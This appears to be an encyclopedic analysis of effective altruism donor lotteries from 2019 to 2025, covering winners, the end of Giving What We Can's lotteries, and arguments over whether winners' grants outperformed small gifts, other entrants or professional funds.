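| Jan 2019 | Centre for Effective Altruism | $500,000 | Ross Rheingans-Yoo | December 2020, on $366,400 |
| Jan 2020 | EA Funds | $100,000 | Echo Nolan | None found |
| Jan 2020 | EA Funds | $500,000 | Elizabeth Barnes | None found |
| Jan 2021 | EA Funds | $20,000 | Not named | None found |
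| Jan 2021 | EA Funds | $100,000 | Not named | None found |
| Jan 2021 | EA Funds | $500,000 | Patrick Brinich-Langlois | Request for advice only |
| Jan 2022 | EA Funds | $100,000 | Backstop | – |
| Jan 2022 | EA Funds | $500,000 | Lorenzo Buonanno | Comments only |
| Jan 2022 | EA Funds | $2 million | Anonymous | None found |
| Jan 2023 | Giving What We Can | $100,000, $500,000 and $2 million | Backstop (all three) | – |
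| Jan 2024 | Giving What We Can | $100,000 | Not named | None found |
| Jan 2025 | Giving What We Can | $200,000 | Anonymous | None found |

There were two $2 million lotteries, one on January 24, 2022 and the other on January 24, 2023. The forum's index gives the 2023 date, while an earlier version gave the 2022 date. An anonymous entrant won the $2 million in 2022 and Buonanno won $500,000, according to results that EA Funds (2021) added to its announcement. In 2023 nobody won any of the three pots, according to an update to Kuhn and Baka's (2022) announcement, *The 2022 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open*. The dates were confused because an editor changed the year in the index but for a time left in a statement that two donors had won.

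In 2023, the backstop had a 74% chance of winning the $100,000 pot and a 96.6% chance of winning the $2 million pot, because entrants had put in only about $26,000 and $68,000 respectively. One commenter worried that a winner would mostly be directing money that the benefactor might have spent more wisely. Buonanno replied that the benefactor had chosen to take part, and that a winner could ask the benefactor to decide.

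Buonanno never wrote a full report on his own $500,000, though he offered to answer questions. He commented that winning had made it worthwhile to ask knowledgeable people whether particular funds were reliable, and that one of the funds probably hadn't been.

Giving What We Can's *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) puts total winnings since 2018 at $4.7 million. Telleen-Lawton, Gleave and Rheingans-Yoo explained how they allocated about $512,000, roughly 11% of the total once the first pot is included. The anonymous winner of January 2022 directed about four times the amount those three explained. In 2021 and 2022 the organisers promised to make grants public by default, but winners and recipients could opt out, and a list of grants wouldn't include the reasons for them.

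### The last lottery

Giving What We Can ran one draw in 2025, on January 29. *The 2024 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open* (Baka, Kuhn and Buonanno, 2024) had offered a pot of $200,000. Twenty-one donors contributed $108,578, and one of them won anonymously.

That April, Giving What We Can announced that it would run no more lotteries. It wanted to concentrate on its main programme, in which people pledge to give away part of their income, and thought another organisation would be better suited to run them. It didn't mention the criticism in *Donor Lotteries Aren't Worth the Effort* (AnonymousEAForumAccount, 2025), published six weeks earlier. It offered to share its code and had begun talks with EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism about taking over, but there is no sign that either did, or that anyone held a draw in 2026. When a forum user asked in December 2025 whether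 there would be a lottery that year, the reply was that Giving What We Can wasn't running one but people could organise their own, as Shulman and Christiano had.

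## Whether the lotteries led to better grants

How good a winner's grants look depends on what they are compared with. Without the lottery, the winner would have given away a smaller sum, and the other entrants would have donated their money too. A professional fund could also have allocated the whole pot. People arguing about donor lotteries often switch between these comparisons, although the evidence on each is different.

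### Compared with the winner's own small gift

The lotteries seem to have helped most with grants that small donors would be unlikely to find or afford. Telleen-Lawton's *Donor Lottery Debrief* describes how winning led him to look for projects he would never have searched for with $5,000. Elizabeth Barnes, who won $500,000 in January 2020, spent about $40,000 on a year's salary for an AI safety researcher in France, a sum few small donors could have paid alone.

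More money doesn't always change a donor's choices, though. Jeff Kaufman (2022) gave his own case as an example in *Mildly Against Donor Locteries*. He had been earning to give, which means working in a well-paid job to donate much of the salary, and his budget was large enough to justify serious research. He did little research, it didn't change his views, and he gave to the same places he would have expected to pick with far less money. Christiano replied that some lottery winners do the same, but that the outcome seemed very different in the two cases he knew most about. He also guessed that Kaufman's budget was closer to a small lottery win than a large one.

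In the same discussion, Buonanno described how winning $500,000 had changed his thinking. A year earlier, with $10,000 to give, he had read criticisms of GiveWell's recommendations but couldn't justify the time to check them. After he won, he studied basic questions he had never looked into, such as how to weigh the interests of people who don't exist yet. He also thought he might well have given to the unreliable fund if he hadn't had a reason to ask around. He called himself "extremely biased" and expected to be able to judge the lottery better in about five years.

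Nearly all the evidence consists of a few winners saying what they would have done if they had lost. No one appears to have written down the entrants' plans before a draw and compared them with the winner's grants. Careful winners are probably the most likely to write about their decisions, and some winners who published nothing may have spent only a few hours on theirs, so the published cases may make the lotteries look better than they were.

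Kaufman suggested that a donor who can find something better than GiveWell or EA Funds should do the research without winning a lottery, then publish it to influence other donors. A commenter who had tried this said it moved some money, but less than hoped. The commenter now had a long list of projects and far too little money to fund them, and was much more inclined to enter a lottery.

### Compared with the other entrants' choices

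An entrant's chance of winning is proportional to their contribution, so the average winner is as skilled as the average entrant, weighted by contribution. Any improvement in the grants has to come from the extra time the winner spends or from projects that need a large sum. One winner's good choices are therefore weak evidence about the format.

This is a problem for the main attempt to quantify the value of a winner's grants. In March 2021 Sempere rated Gleave's grants on a scale where an excellent blog post is worth about 10 units, a fairly valuable research paper about 100, and a particularly valuable paper about 1,000. He gave 80% intervals, which should contain the true value four times out of five.

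| What Sempere estimated | Units, 80% interval |
|---|---|
| The grants | 500 to 4,000 |
| Gleave winning instead of another entrant | −50 to 500 |
| Gleave's report | 50 to 250 |

To value the grants, he assumed that they paid for new staff on $20,000 to $40,000 a year, each producing 10 to 50 units a month. That gives 2.5 to 5 years of work, worth 300 to 3,000 units. He then divided the credit between the funders and the recipients, and added something for the boost to ALLFED's status. Using another method, he estimated only 2 to 15 units per person per month for an AI safety organisation. He thought ALLFED might really have been about five times as productive when it was starting up, but an error in either estimate could also explain the gap.

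The range of −50 to 500 addresses the question most directly, because it is the only one that compares Gleave's grants with another use of the same $100,000. Sempere summarised Gleave's win as worth roughly one fairly valuable paper. He called the figure an educated guess and admitted that he had no good way to break the problem into parts. The other entrants he recognised struck him as intelligent and savvy, so he first thought that he wouldn't pay much to have Gleave win again. He became more favourable when he learned that Gleave had joined the Long-Term Future Fund.

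This figure wouldn't show whether the lottery helped, even if it were precise, because it compares Gleave with another *winner*, who would also have had $100,000 and a reason to do research. If every entrant would have chosen grants as well as Gleave did, the figure would be zero, even if the lottery had doubled the good their money did.

In a comment on Sempere's post, Misha Yagudin suggested separately estimating the gain from pooling the money, the quality of Gleave's grants compared with a typical winner's, and side effects such as Gleave's later grantmaking. He thought a quick survey of entrants could show where they would otherwise have given. Their answers would be the most useful evidence on whether the lotteries led to better grants, but there is no sign that anyone collected them.

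Yagudin also objected that the $100,000 would have gone to charity anyway. Sempere replied that he had already divided the credit, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out the value of joint work. But dividing credit is different from subtracting what would have happened otherwise. In a simplified version of Yagudin's model, a careful winner does *V* units of good with the pot, and the entrants would have done a fraction *X* of that by choosing quickly. The winner's care then adds

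(1 − *X*) × *V*

The Shapley method gives half of this to the winner and half to the people who supplied the money. If *X* is 1, the winner's care adds nothing, however good the grants are. Sempere had given the winner a share of 0.3 to 0.5. In Yagudin's model, that means *X* is between 0 and 0.4, so careful giving would have to be at least two and a half times as good as quick giving. Sempere denied assuming this, because he had based the share on a guess about how many parties deserved credit. He later agreed that it would make more sense to judge the evaluation separately from the funding.

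Gleave's grants also scored far higher than a review of AI safety charities that Sempere estimated had moved between $100,000 and $1 million. Sempere agreed that this was weird. It happened partly because Sempere had given the reviewer only a third of the credit. By May 2021 he had listed three mistakes that commenters had found in his evaluations of ten posts, including too little allowance for harm from Gleave's report. He had spent perhaps 10 to 30 hours on the whole exercise and had warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously.

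A lottery could also make a group's giving worse even if each entrant is right to enter. A commenter on Deere and Vollmer's 2020 appeal pointed out that one person thinks somewhat harder while everyone else stops. Some who stop may know more than the winner and be more likely to write something useful. A defender of the lottery replied that many shallow analyses resemble each other, so a few deeper ones are worth more. That is convincing for donors who would each have spent an hour reading the same few websites, but less so for those who would have done serious research anyway.

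### Compared with a professional fund

In the February 2025 critique, AnonymousEAForumAccount argued that choosing evaluators at random ignores skill. EA Funds picks its managers for their ability, and they gain experience from one round to the next, while each lottery winner starts from scratch. The critic also thought EA Funds had a better record of publishing its reasoning. The critic wrote that it would be quite surprising if a random effective altruist who spent a 40-hour week on research could beat a fund manager. The critic found success more plausible after about 500 hours, but that is a lot of work for a pot of $100,000 to $200,000.

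Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that entering makes sense even if the grants are no better, because of the time it saves. He said he could still give the pot to EA Funds if he didn't trust his own judgement. Another commenter, Larks, said that a winner who checks more carefully than the entrants would have does more research per dollar, whether or not the winner publishes it.

The critic accepted that winners could defer to a fund but worried that they would overestimate themselves, and saw no evidence that any had deferred. In 2021 Brinich-Langlois likewise noted that the earlier winners who had written about their decisions gave directly to charities. However, Rheingans-Yoo's $100,000 for Fast Grants left the choice of projects to its reviewers. Buonanno wrote that he had been "silly" not to give to funds the year before he won, so winning may have made him more willing to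 defer.

Winners may also feel social pressure not to hand the pot to a fund, because doing so can feel like wasting the win. One defender of the lottery wrote that they would change their mind if many winners favoured their own grants and had a worse record than EA Funds. Nobody seems to have made that comparison, and it would be difficult with so few public grants.

Professional grantmakers also funded two of Gleave's four recipients in 2018, which suggests that some of his choices were reasonable by their standards but doesn't show that his grants were better than theirs. Sempere recalled that EA Funds was less active in 2017 and harder for outsiders to understand, so a fund was a weaker alternative to the lottery when Gleave entered. Kaufman agreed that the case for lotteries had been stronger when fewer people worked full time on allocating effective altruists' money. Christiano disagreed,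 arguing that small donors still had to decide which of those people to trust. He guessed that the money and the time spent allocating it had both grown about fourfold since 2016.

A professional fund doesn't necessarily spend long on each grant either. In the round before Brinich-Langlois wrote his post, the Long-Term Future Fund had six people working part-time, and he described it as evaluating many applications quickly. A lottery winner could easily spend longer on one grant than the fund would, though the fund's managers would usually know more at the start.

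Giving What We Can recommended funds to most donors even while it ran the lottery. Townsend and Hoeijmakers (2022), in *Why Giving What We Can recommends using expert-led charitable funds*, pointed out that a fund can learn when a charity needs money, monitor how the charity spends it, and provide a steady income. A lottery winner can do some of this, but not for long, because they have only a single pot of money.

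Christiano replied that people considering a fund should usually enter a lottery instead, up to about 5–10% of the money the fund moves in a year. The winner could then investigate the fund properly. He thought it would be healthier for funds to answer to a few randomly chosen donors with time to look closely than to many donors who skim their materials. Giving What We Can planned to evaluate the funds itself, but donors would then have to decide whether to trust Giving What We Can.

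Townsend also preferred a few deep investigations to many shallow ones, but he thought Giving What We Can would do less good if it recommended lotteries by default. Many of its visitors had never heard of effective altruism, and learning to trust a lottery could take them as long as choosing a fund. He thought a lottery was better for someone who understood how it worked, could give well with more research, and would have time to do it. That is a sensible rule, but probably few people meet all three conditions.

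### How much better the grants would have to be

The critic's point about research time can be put in numbers. Let *g* be the proportional gain over giving the pot to a fund, *H* the hours of research, *w* the value of an hour, and *P* the pot. Research pays when

*g* > (*H* × *w*) / *P*

If an hour of the winner's time is worth $50 and the pot is $100,000, spending 40 hours costs $2,000, so the winner has to do 2% better than the fund to make up for it. Spending 500 hours costs $25,000 and requires a 25% gain. With a $500,000 pot, the required gains fall to 0.4% and 5%. With the $100,000 pot and time worth $200 an hour, they rise to 8% and 100%.

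Nobody could measure a 2% gain. The top of Sempere's range for Gleave's grants is eight times the bottom, so even a 25% difference would be too small to detect. Bad judgement can also lose much more than the research time is worth. A winner who spends 40 hours and then picks grants 10% worse than the fund's loses the equivalent of $10,000, plus $2,000 of time.

Being able to defer to a fund helps a winner who can tell when the fund is the better choice. Suppose a week of research has a one in ten chance of finding something 20% better than the fund, and the winner otherwise gives to the fund. The average gain is 2%, just enough to justify the 40 hours of research. An overconfident winner, who mistakes worse projects for better ones, doesn't get this benefit.

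A lottery can also save the losing entrants time. If each of the 21 people in the last draw would otherwise have spent two hours choosing a charity, the 20 who lost saved 40 hours in total, enough to offset a week of research by the winner. But if they would have given to EA Funds without any research, as the critic would prefer, they saved almost no time.

Delay may reduce the value of a grant by more than the research time is worth. The forum post *reasons why one might not give to a donor lottery* cites a 2018 survey by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in which effective altruist organisations discounted future donations by a median of 16% a year. 80,000 Hours cautioned against making major changes of plan because of these figures. If the rate is right, $100,000 that arrives a year late has to do 16% more good per dollar to make up for the delay. That is equivalent to $16,000, or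 320 hours of research at $50 an hour. The half of Telleen-Lawton's pot that he held for more than three years would have had to do over 50% more good per dollar. Investing the money would offset part of the loss from waiting.

### What small donors give up by entering

Some donors know of an opportunity that nobody else would fund. The same post quotes Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, on the example of buying a laptop for a promising person who is changing careers and has run into unexpected costs. The time needed to explain the situation to another funder could be worth more than the laptop. Such a donor may do more good per dollar with $200 than with $20,000, so a lottery could draw money away from the kind of unusual gift that its supporters want.

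Vollmer conceded this while promoting the lottery. He said that if a donor had an unusual idea that was unlikely to get funding elsewhere, he would rather they support it than enter. Someone else in the discussion replied that most small donors give to well-established charities anyway. Both can be right, since one good unusual gift may matter more than many ordinary ones.

Kaufman accepted most of the theoretical case for lotteries but thought they were probably slightly harmful overall, mainly because they make it harder to explain your giving to other people. If a friend asks where you gave this year, you might have to say that you traded $10,000 for a 1% chance of directing $1 million, and lost. The friend may find this fascinating, but Kaufman expected more people to suspect a flaw or conclude that you had gambled the money away. Your answer also doesn't tell the friend where to give,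 which may be what they wanted to know.

Christiano suggested that entrants still form a best guess about where they would donate and, if it's easy, give about 10% of their money there directly. They could then talk about a charity from experience and mention the lottery only to people who might like it. He thought quite a few people, especially in technology and finance, responded well to the idea. Buonanno recommended giving half directly, and said that telling people you donate most of your income gets an even worse reaction than telling them about the lottery.

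Another commenter, Linch, doubted that Kaufman's concern applied to most donors, because few inspire others to give a total larger than their own donations. Kaufman replied that donors only have to inspire more giving than the lottery gains through better research, which he thought was small. Linch agreed that this was a good argument and guessed that the two effects were about the same size, though nobody in the exchange had data on either.

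Direct gifts also keep donors in the habit of choosing. Someone who enters every year for 40 years with a 1% chance of winning has about a 67% chance of never directing a pot. With a 10% chance each year, that falls to about 1.5%, so people who would find repeated losses discouraging can enter smaller lotteries. Giving a tenth of the money directly may not preserve the habit, however. The lottery is supposed to make the winner think harder because more money is at stake, and by the same reasoning donors will think less about the small part they give directly.
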